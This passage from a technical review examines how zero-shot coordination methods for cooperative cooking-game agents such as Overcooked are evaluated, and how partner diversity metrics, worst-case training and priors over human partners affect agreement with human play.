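When two neighbouring methods swap places, the sum of d² is 2, so the correlation for five methods is 1 − 12/120 = 0.90. Of the 120 possible orders, one matches the human ranking exactly and four differ from it by a single swap of neighbours, so a random ranking would have a correlation of at least 0.90 in 5 of 120 cases. It would have a correlation of −0.90 or less equally often, which gives a p-value of 10/120, or about 0.08. Even perfect agreement has a p-value of 2/120, or about 0.02.

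Part of the agreement comes from self-play, the easiest method to rank, which was last in all eight rankings. Without it, the correlations in Coordination Ring fall to 0.80 for ZSC-Eval and human proxies and 0.40 for self-play agents. In Counter Circuit they become 1.00 for ZSC-Eval, 0.20 for human proxies and −0.80 for self-play agents. With four methods, perfect agreement has a p-value of 2/24, or about 0.08 again.

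The evidence that ZSC-Eval is better than a human proxy is even weaker. The two tied in Coordination Ring, and in Counter Circuit the proxy's ranking differed from the human ranking only in swapping HSP and the entropy method. With a different set of five methods, the same proxy might do better or ZSC-Eval worse. The result for self-play agents is more worrying, because testing with them in Counter Circuit ranked COLE first and HSP fourth, and testing with people reversed those two positions.

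The comparison is also circular in a milder way. HSP builds many of its training partners from rewards for events, much as ZSC-Eval builds its test partners, so the benchmark may favour HSP. HSP came first in nearly half of the benchmark's Overcooked comparisons. People also ranked it first in Counter Circuit, so its high scores aren't just a product of the test. In Coordination Ring, however, ZSC-Eval ranked it one place higher than people did.

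### Stronger partners are a harder test

ZSC-Eval found a weakness that an average over all partners can hide. Wang, Zhang and colleagues split the test partners at the median self-play return and called the higher-scoring half experts. The ego agents achieved a smaller share of the best-response return with experts than with the other partners, and enlarging the training population improved results with experts less. They suggest that current methods don't generate enough varied experts to train with.

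Some of the gap may arise because the two groups of partners require different things of an agent. If a partner contributes little, the best response does most of the cooking, and any agent that can cook alone will perform nearly as well. A skilled partner's best response may depend on a precise division of labour, so an agent new to that partner can lose more by following the wrong convention. Whether or not this explains the gap, a test set made up mostly of weak partners would tend to miss gaps in an agent's knowledge of conventions.

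The choice of kitchen also affects the results. In two of the standard kitchens, Forced Coordination and Asymmetric Advantages, the methods performed similarly and even self-play did well. The differences were larger in kitchens with several recipes, and larger training populations clearly improved results only there. A developer who enlarges a population and sees no benefit may be testing in a kitchen where one way of working is enough.

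Wang, Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their test partners may not fully represent deployment partners. Someone who understands the task thoroughly has to choose the events by hand, and a complete list is hard to make. For example, their Overcooked settings give movement a weight of 0, so the test may miss collisions between cooks who circulate in opposite directions.

In *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner*, Yang, Jeong and colleagues (2026) apply the same approach to agents that can see only part of the kitchen. For a cooking game called Burrito, they define nine preferences, such as liking or disliking washing plates, in three groups of three. Each group gives 2³ = 8 combinations, so there are 24 candidates per kitchen. They choose the 12 whose best responses have the highest determinant, after dividing each event's count by its largest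 count in the pool so that common events don't dominate.

The training partners come from a different procedure, population entropy, which avoids the simplest form of circularity. In a kitchen called Open, the new agent earned an average reward of 249.0 with the selected partners, and the next-best agent earned 165.5. In a separate test of three agents, 66 people also scored highest with the new one. But the selection step keeps half of a small pool, so the test depends more on the nine preferences than on the determinant. None of the preferences concerns movement, although one of the kitchens is a narrow loop. Yang and colleagues also report average reward instead of BR-Prox, which gives more weight to partners with whom an agent can earn a high reward.

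### Cross-play and people can disagree

Simmons and colleagues note that researchers rarely test directly whether cross-play rankings hold with people, which their own planned study will do. Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026) report figures that allow a comparison in *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*. Their method, State-Blocked Coordination (SBC), generates partners that are penalised for getting close to particular game states, which forces them to find other ways to play. The ego agent then trains with these partners and with copies of itself.

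The researchers tested SBC and six other methods in the five original Overcooked kitchens. For cross-play, they trained each method with ten seeds and paired agents from different seeds of the same method. They also paired the agents with human proxies and with 40 people who each played 35 one-minute games.

SBC came first in nearly every test. With human proxies and with people, it had the highest score in all five kitchens. In cross-play it came first in four kitchens and was just behind self-play in the fifth, Asymmetric Advantages, with 493 against 499. It also had the highest average with partners generated by other methods.

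The order of the other methods was much less stable. The table compares six of the seven methods. The third column is the average, across kitchens, of cross-play return as a share of what self-play agents earn with their own partners in the same kitchen. Averaging shares keeps kitchens with high scores from dominating. E3T trains the ego agent with a copy of itself that sometimes moves at random, and GAMMA samples partners from a generative model.

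| Method | Average cross-play return | Average share of self-play return | Deliveries per game with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| SBC | 278.6 | 99% | 2.9 |
| Fictitious Co-Play | 223.8 | 76% | 1.4 |
| Self-play | 153.8 | 43% | 1.2 |
| GAMMA | 153.4 | 56% | 1.4 |
| E3T | 126.4 | 44% | 2.6 |
| Population entropy | 107.6 | 44% | 2.1 |

A developer who had used cross-play to choose the second-best method would have chosen badly. Fictitious Co-Play ranked second in cross-play by either measure, but people made only about half as many deliveries with it as with E3T. E3T and self-play earned almost the same share in cross-play, but people made more than twice as many deliveries with E3T as with self-play. The rank correlation between cross-play results and deliveries with people is 0.03 for the average returns and 0.52 for the shares, though neither figure is precise with only six methods.

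In cross-play, each method's agents were paired only with one another, so a high score may reflect how alike they are. Pairing the agents with people tested all the methods more equally. E3T's random moves may also have prepared its agents for human mistakes, although Kang and colleagues didn't test this.

The human results are also a useful check on SBC, because Kang and colleagues chose its settings for each kitchen from experiments that measured cross-play. That choice may have inflated SBC's cross-play scores, but it is less likely to explain why SBC also did best with people.

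### Changing the test partners

Rankings may also depend on which partners a researcher selects from a pool. Wang, Chuang and colleagues checked this for CooT in Coordination Ring. They tested four methods with ten partners selected for high BR-Div, then with two more sets of partners drawn at random. One of the methods, behaviour cloning, imitates recorded best responses. The last column shows the average return when 36 people played with the same four kinds of agent.

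| Method | Selected for BR-Div | Random set 1 | Random set 2 | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CooT | 38.3 | 46.0 | 47.3 | 63.5 |
| Population entropy | 40.3 | 36.6 | 38.1 | 53.0 |
| HSP | 41.1 | 46.5 | 36.1 | 40.5 |
| Behaviour cloning | 26.2 | 30.8 | 33.8 | 51.0 |

Wang, Chuang and colleagues conclude that relative performance is stable across the three sets. That is true of behaviour cloning, which came last every time, but the order of the other three methods changed with each set. HSP went from first to third and CooT from third to first. Many of these differences are small compared with the variation between training runs, so the tests may be unable to separate the top three.

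The human ranking was different again. HSP, which came first with two of the simulated sets, came last with people, and behaviour cloning moved up to third. The rank correlation with the human results is −0.40 for the partners selected for BR-Div, −0.20 for the first random set and 0.80 for the second. With only four methods, these correlations could easily arise by chance, so they don't show that random selection is better. But with the same methods and the same kitchen, the researchers could have reported good or poor agreement with people, depending on which ten partners they had drawn.

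## Does good coverage require assumptions about real partners?

An agent's average score depends on how often it meets each kind of partner, so two sets of test partners can rank the same agents differently. The partners an agent meets in deployment also come in some set of proportions, and a diversity metric contains no information about those proportions.

Suppose everyone who plays the corner game follows one of four conventions, one for each corner, and players with different conventions always fail. Of the people the ego agent will meet, 60% go to corner A, 30% to B, 8% to C and 2% to D. The developer can train the agent for only two corners. If the agent can tell where its partner is going, it succeeds with everyone who goes to either of those corners and fails with everyone else.

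| Conventions learned | BRDiv | Jensen-Shannon divergence | Expected success |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 6 | 0.69 | 0.90 |
| A and C | 6 | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| A and D | 6 | 0.69 | 0.62 |
| B and C | 6 | 0.69 | 0.38 |
| B and D | 6 | 0.69 | 0.32 |
| C and D | 6 | 0.69 | 0.10 |

Both metrics give all six pairs the same score, so a developer who relied on them could do no better than pick a pair at random, with an expected success of 0.50. A developer with even a rough idea of the frequencies would choose A and B.

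A developer who could train for all four corners wouldn't face this choice, but the agent would still have to act before it knew its partner. Suppose both players choose simultaneously in each of several rounds. An agent that starts with A succeeds in the first round 60% of the time, and one that starts with D succeeds 2% of the time. If the agent sees only whether it succeeded, it has to try the corners one by one. Trying them from most to least common results in 0.52 failed rounds on average, compared with 2.48 in the reverse order. That difference is serious in a three-round game, though trivial over a thousand rounds.

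The frequencies also affect how the agent should interpret a partner's early moves. A partner who steps left from the centre may be heading for A, at the top left, or D, at the bottom left. If half the partners heading for each corner go left first, this partner is going to A with probability 0.30/(0.30 + 0.01), or 97%. An agent that had practised equally with both groups would treat the two corners as equally likely.

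A prior over partners is an assumption about which partners are possible and how likely each one is. Training with a pool of partners involves a prior even if the developer never chose one. Villin, Kleine Buening and Dimitrakakis (2025) point out in *A Minimax Approach to Ad Hoc Teamwork* that researchers commonly give every member of the pool equal weight, which best prepares the agent for partners drawn uniformly from that pool.

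### Preparing for the worst case

A developer can try to do without frequencies by preparing for the worst case. Villin and colleagues set this up as a contest between the ego agent and an adversary who chooses the prior. The agent's policy π should achieve

max over π, min over β, of Σₚ β(p) J(π, p),

where β(p) is the probability that the adversary gives to partner p. The adversary can do no better than put all the probability on the partner with whom the agent earns least. The agent therefore tries to make its lowest return as high as possible.

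In a single round of the corner game, an agent that picks each corner with probability 1/4 scores 0.25 with every partner, whatever the partner frequencies are. No other policy guarantees as much. With the frequencies in the illustration, an agent that always goes to A averages 0.60, which is 0.35 higher. The guarantee may still be worth the lower average when one failure would be a disaster. Villin and colleagues give surgery as an example.

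Their experiments suggest that the penalty can be much smaller in practice. They trained agents with ten partners in two kitchens of a cooking game similar to Overcooked. One agent trained with the partners weighted by the adversary's prior, and another with the partners weighted equally. They tested both agents with ten new partners generated by the same procedure and on scenarios from Melting Pot, an existing collection of multi-agent games.

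| | Worst-case training | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|
| Average return with training partners | 266.9 | 209.7 |
| Average return with new partners | 195.7 | 151.4 |
| Lowest return with new partners | 66.0 | 33.6 |
| Average return in Melting Pot scenarios | 273.8 | 171.8 |
| Lowest return in Melting Pot scenarios | 224.9 | 106.3 |

The worst-case agent did better even on average. The first row calls for some caution, because a fully trained equal-weights agent would have the highest possible average with its own training partners. This one had evidently not finished learning. Part of the worst-case agent's advantage may be that its training made learning easier by giving it more practice with difficult partners.

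### Which partners are possible?

An agent's worst-case score depends on which partners the developer chooses to include. Suppose the developer adds a partner who never leaves the centre of the grid. Every ego agent scores 0 with this partner, so every agent's worst-case score is 0, whether it has mastered all four corners or stands still.

Villin and colleagues rule this out by assuming that, with every partner in the pool, at least two ego policies earn different returns. This is still an assumption about partners, though they consider it realistic for cooperative tasks, and it probably is.

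Even a partner that isn't hopeless can dominate the result. Villin and colleagues also tested worst-case training in a three-round Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. The pool had nine partners, one of which always defected. The worst-case agent learned mainly to defect and did not learn a sensible response to a partner that cooperated. At worst, it fell 9.00 points short of the best possible return with a partner in the pool, while the equal-weights agent fell at most 4.97 points short.

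One alternative is to minimise this shortfall, or regret, instead of maximising the lowest return. The partner who never moves then no longer affects the result, because no agent could have done better with it. But the problem remains with the cooks described earlier who help only if their teammate first makes a particular sequence of ten moves. Each of them has a good best response, and no agent can perform all 60 million sequences at once. Every ego agent therefore has nearly the maximum regret with some of these cooks, so worst-case regret doesn't distinguish good agents from bad ones either.

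Research on ad hoc teamwork deals with this problem by restricting the set. Rahman and colleagues' feasibility condition, which requires that some policy can do reasonably well with each evaluation partner, is one version. Wang, Nativi and colleagues use a similar condition in ROTATE. They call a partner competent if

J(p, BR(p)) ≥ K,

and define the worst case over competent partners only. The threshold K settles how weak a partner can be before the developer stops preparing for it. If K is too high, it excludes beginners. If it is too low, it admits partners with whom nobody can achieve much.

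ROTATE's training objective adds λ times a partner's return with its best response to the ego agent's regret, and the weight λ plays the role of this threshold. For one version of the objective, Wang, Nativi and colleagues prove that a partner who maximises it earns at least

(λ × R_max + R_min) / (λ + 1)

with its best response. R_max is the highest return that any partner can earn with its best response, and R_min is the lowest that any partner can earn with the current ego agent. If these are 10 and 0, a weight of 1 guarantees partners who can earn at least 5, and a weight of 4 guarantees at least 8. A developer who sets λ is therefore deciding what sort of partner the agent should expect.

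The competence condition excludes partners who can't contribute, but it allows the cooks who wait for a secret sequence, because they work well with the right teammate. A partner can be competent at the start of a game and still sabotage it later, so Wang, Nativi and colleagues also reward partners for remaining competent in the situations that come up with the ego agent. This assumes that real partners keep cooperating after a teammate's mistake. The assumption is reasonable, since most people probably do, but it would exclude someone who gives up in frustration.

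The worst-case guarantees also weaken quickly outside the training pool. Villin and colleagues prove that if a new partner is within a distance ε of a training partner, the ego agent's returns with the two differ by less than

ε × T² × r / 2,

where T is the number of timesteps and r is the largest reward available in one step. The distance is the biggest gap between the two partners' action probabilities in any state, added up over the actions. For a 400-step Overcooked game with a reward of 20 per soup, a guarantee to within one soup requires ε to be no more than 2/400², or 0.0000125. Two partners who always make different moves in just one state are 2 apart. An agent may do well with people anyway, but this theorem gives no useful guarantee that it will.

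### Where a prior can come from

Developers who accept that they need a prior have several places to get one.

| Assumption about people | What the developer needs | Whom it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| They play nearly optimally for the game's reward | The game itself | People with other preferences |
| They pursue a hidden reward of their own | A list of events that people might care about, and a lot of computing power | People whose habits the events don't describe, or who change their behaviour |
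| They usually choose well, with random lapses | The game's reward and an estimate of the error rate | People who make the same mistake repeatedly |
| They resemble recorded players | Recordings of suitable people | People and situations missing from the recordings |

Limits on reaction time and perception, which Simmons and colleagues used in Lunar Lander, are another possible source.

Most self-play populations assume near-optimal play. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* shows how this assumption fails in Distant Tomato, a kitchen where either onion or tomato soup earns a reward but tomatoes require more walking. Every partner that Fictitious Co-Play generated there cooked only onions. When paired with a scripted cook that kept putting tomatoes in the pot, agents trained with three existing population methods, all of which assume that partners pursue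 the game's reward, averaged between 15.6 and 23.3, while agents trained with the paper's own method, HSP, averaged 277.9.

HSP gives its partners hidden rewards for events, much as ZSC-Eval does, and discards partners whose event counts are too similar. In the experiments, the partners it kept made up half of the training pool, and partners from the population entropy method made up the rest.

The paper also proves that any policy that depends only on the current state is optimal under some hidden reward. A hidden reward that is always zero is enough to make this true, because every policy is optimal when nothing the partner does changes its reward. But a model that can fit any behaviour doesn't predict which behaviour is likely. HSP's predictions come from the list of events and the range of weights, and the paper acknowledges that choosing the events takes knowledge of the game.

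In the simplest model of noisily rational behaviour, called Boltzmann rationality, a person chooses action a with probability proportional to

exp(β × value of a).

A person with a high β nearly always picks the best action, and a person with a β of 0 chooses at random. Suppose β is 1, an onion is worth 2 to the team, and a tomato is worth 1. The model then gives a cook a 27% chance of picking a tomato. Even after the cook picks ten tomatoes in a row, the chance of an eleventh is still 27%, because the model treats each one as an independent mistake.

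Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, address this by assigning probabilities to whole policies instead of single actions, so that one person's choices are consistent over time. Suppose a model starts with a 27% chance that the cook picks tomatoes 95% of the time, and a 73% chance that the cook picks onions 95% of the time. After two tomatoes, it predicts a third with probability 94%. The model can therefore infer a person's habits from their actions during a single game. Laidlaw and Dragan report that their prior predicts people and supports collaboration as well as imitation models do, with far less data.

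A developer could not have derived the frequencies in the corner example from any of these theories. Each corner gives the same reward, so a prior based on the game's reward must give the four conventions equal probability. Hidden rewards could favour A, but only if the developer already knew to set the weights that way. The 60% who go to A may do so because of where they learned to play, which the developer could discover only by observing people.

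### What does human data add?

Liang and colleagues ran a human study of GAMMA, their generative model of partners, that included versions with and without human data. GAMMA trains one network to compress a recorded game into a list of 16 numbers, and another to predict a player's next action from those numbers and the game so far. Each new list then gives a new partner, which may combine habits from several of the original players.

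For the human-adapted version, the researchers fine-tuned a model of simulated partners on human games. They averaged the lists of numbers for those games and sampled training partners from around that average. They used a fairly small set of recordings, with 15 games of about 1,200 timesteps each for Counter Circuit and 38 games of about 400 each for Multi-strategy Counter.

The table shows average scores with people. "Direct" means the ego agent trained with the simulated partners themselves or, in the fourth row, with one partner that imitates human players.

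| Source of training partners | Counter Circuit, direct | Counter Circuit, GAMMA | Multi-strategy Counter, direct | Multi-strategy Counter, GAMMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fictitious Co-Play | 26.2 | 57.9 | 34.4 | 65.4 |
| CoMeDi | 56.9 | 72.2 | 27.1 | 34.7 |
| Population entropy | 76.2 | 81.1 | 64.0 | 88.3 |
| Human data only | 53.5 | 59.7 | 85.3 | 77.5 |
| Population entropy and human data | – | 91.1 | – | 93.1 |

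The human-adapted agent had the highest score in both kitchens. Its lead over the best agent trained without human data was 10.0 points in Counter Circuit, almost three times the standard error of the difference. In Multi-strategy Counter, the lead was only 4.8 points, which could easily be due to chance. So the human data probably helped in Counter Circuit and may have helped in Multi-strategy Counter.

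Human data alone wasn't enough in Counter Circuit, where both agents trained only on it did worse than the entropy agent, which used none. GAMMA's advantage was also uneven. It didn't significantly improve on the entropy population in Counter Circuit, and when trained only on human data in Multi-strategy Counter, it scored lower than the single imitation.

TALENTS, a later method described in *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025), outperformed GAMMA without using any human data. It also learns a generative model of partners, but then sorts them into clusters of similar strategies. The ego agent trains with partners from each cluster and receives the cluster's label, so it can learn a separate response to each cluster. In one kitchen, the best number of clusters was 11.

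With a new partner, TALENTS has to work out which cluster fits. It starts with equal weights on all the clusters, and each cluster predicts the partner's next action. At every step, the weights change in two stages:

1. TALENTS multiplies each weight by the probability that the cluster gave to the partner's actual move, raised to the power 0.2, and rescales the weights to add up to 1.
2. It takes away 40% of every weight and shares the total equally among the clusters.

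With 11 clusters, the sharing keeps every weight above about 3.6%, so the agent never rules out a strategy completely and can respond when a partner changes plan. When the researchers swapped the partner halfway through the game in simulation, a version of TALENTS without the sharing failed to adjust and earned less in the second half.

The researchers recruited 119 people for the human study of TALENTS. Each played a four-minute game with each of three agents in one of three kitchens. TALENTS scored significantly higher than both GAMMA and an agent trained directly with the same simulated partners. The statistics imply that about 86 people remained in the score comparison after the researchers removed inactive players. All three agents were trained without human data, so the study doesn't show that TALENTS would beat the human-adapted version of GAMMA.

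TALENTS depends less than most methods on knowing how common each strategy is, because it can learn a lot about a partner in four minutes. It still needs a prior about which strategies exist. For the human study, that prior came from 24 simulated cooks with hand-chosen preferences, such as liking or disliking washing plates. The paper acknowledges that its agent can truly generalise only to partners who behave like those in its training data.

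### Varying the kitchens instead of the partners

The most important evidence against the need for a partner prior is in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (Jha, Carvalho and colleagues, 2025). Its method, CEC, uses self-play in many kitchens, drawn from a generator that can produce about 10¹⁷ layouts. It has no partner population or diversity metric.

Eighty people tested the agents, half of them in Coordination Ring and half in Counter Circuit. CEC had never trained in either kitchen, but it scored significantly higher than a Fictitious Co-Play agent that had. People also rated it the most enjoyable and least frustrating partner, and it bumped into them less often than the other agents did. Agents trained by ordinary self-play in a single kitchen do badly with unfamiliar partners, so the variety of kitchens must account for much of CEC's success.

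Suppose the two players in the corner game start in new places every game and earn slightly less the later they arrive. An agent that always goes to A loses reward when both players start near C. It would earn more by learning a rule such as "meet at the corner nearest to us both". Two agents that learned this rule separately will usually meet, even though neither has practised with a stranger. A person may well follow the same rule because it makes sense given the layout.

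The developer has still made an assumption by choosing what varies, and the result depends on that choice. If the players always start in the centre and only the size of the grid changes, every corner remains equally good, so self-play will settle on an arbitrary one, as before. Even with varied starting places, the agent gets no practice with a partner who always prefers A.

Jha and colleagues made several such choices in their generator. It takes the walls of one of the five original Overcooked kitchens, scatters onions, plates, pots and serving counters along them, and sometimes rotates the result. They excluded layouts that matched the originals, but the kitchens people played in were still close to what the agent had practised on, with familiar walls and the equipment in new places. In training, the partner was always a copy of the agent, with the same goal and similar skill, so varying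 the layouts would not produce a cook who refuses to touch onions.

The approach also works less well when a task has more equally good solutions. In one of Jha and colleagues' simpler games, two players start on opposite sides of a grid and earn reward by going to different green squares. With new partners, CEC earned 0.931 of the maximum reward, close to the 0.955 that an ideal partner would earn. When the researchers added two pink squares worth the same reward, CEC's score fell to 0.404. It still beat Fictitious Co-Play's 0.251, but its agents often failed to coordinate. Zhang and colleagues saw a similar weakness in their game with two goals.

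E3T, which trained in the test kitchens, scored highest with people, ahead of CEC. The random moves in its self-play amount to a very simple prior that a partner acts like the agent but makes random mistakes. E3T doesn't maximise a diversity metric over a population either, so a large, varied pool isn't the only way to prepare for people.

CEC replaces much of the prior over partners with a prior over environments. It assumes that people's conventions largely follow from the layout and the task, so an agent that learns rules suited to many layouts will fit in with people. This can be an advantage, because the developer of a household robot may know far more about the range of kitchens than about the habits of the people in them. It helps less when people's choices come from taste, culture or habit. Other-Play similarly replaces part of the prior over partners with the assumption that other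 developers use the same method.

### When the prior is wrong

A developer who relies on a prior can leave out real people. Suppose that, in the corner example, the developer watches 20 people and trains the agent only for the corners they use. There is a 67% chance (0.98²⁰) that none of them goes to D, and a 19% chance that none goes to C. If none goes to C, the agent may have no response to a convention that one person in twelve follows.

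A method can also miss people who are in its data because of how it summarises that data. GAMMA's human-adapted version samples partners from around the average of the recorded players. If a single number described each player, with half the players at −3 and half at 3, the average would be 0, where there are no players. Sampling around 0 with a standard deviation of 1 would put only about 2% of the simulated partners within one unit of each group. GAMMA uses 16 numbers and fine-tunes the model on the human games, so it may avoid this problem, but a developer should check for it.

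Liang and colleagues ran into a related problem in an earlier round of human tests. They compared two ways of adapting the generative model to human recordings, retraining the whole model or only the part that predicts actions. Retraining the whole model worked better in Counter Circuit. In Multi-strategy Counter, where they had only 11 recordings, it scored 34 with people, while retraining only the action-predicting part scored 104. They suspected that the fully retrained model had fitted the few recordings too closely, and stronger limits on the retraining later brought the two versions roughly level.

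Priors can also go out of date or be wrong in a new place. If the developer trains for A and B and then sells the agent in a country where the four frequencies are reversed, expected success drops from 0.90 to 0.10.

Small errors do much less damage. In the original example, A and B remain the best pair even if every frequency is off by 0.10, because B's frequency would still be at least 0.20 and C's at most 0.18. Villin and colleagues mention a compromise that uses this kind of tolerance, in which the developer starts with an estimated prior and prepares for the worst distribution within some distance of it. The developer has to choose the distance, but doesn't have to treat the estimate as exact or ignore it.

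Including unlikely partners in training may also do little harm to an agent's performance with likely ones. In Distant Tomato, human players who preferred onions averaged 340.3 with the HSP agent, which had also practiced with tomato cooks, and 343.7 with the Fictitious Co-Play agent, which had prepared only for onion cooks. HSP was also the only one of the four agents tested that correctly added tomatoes to a pot that already had some in it.
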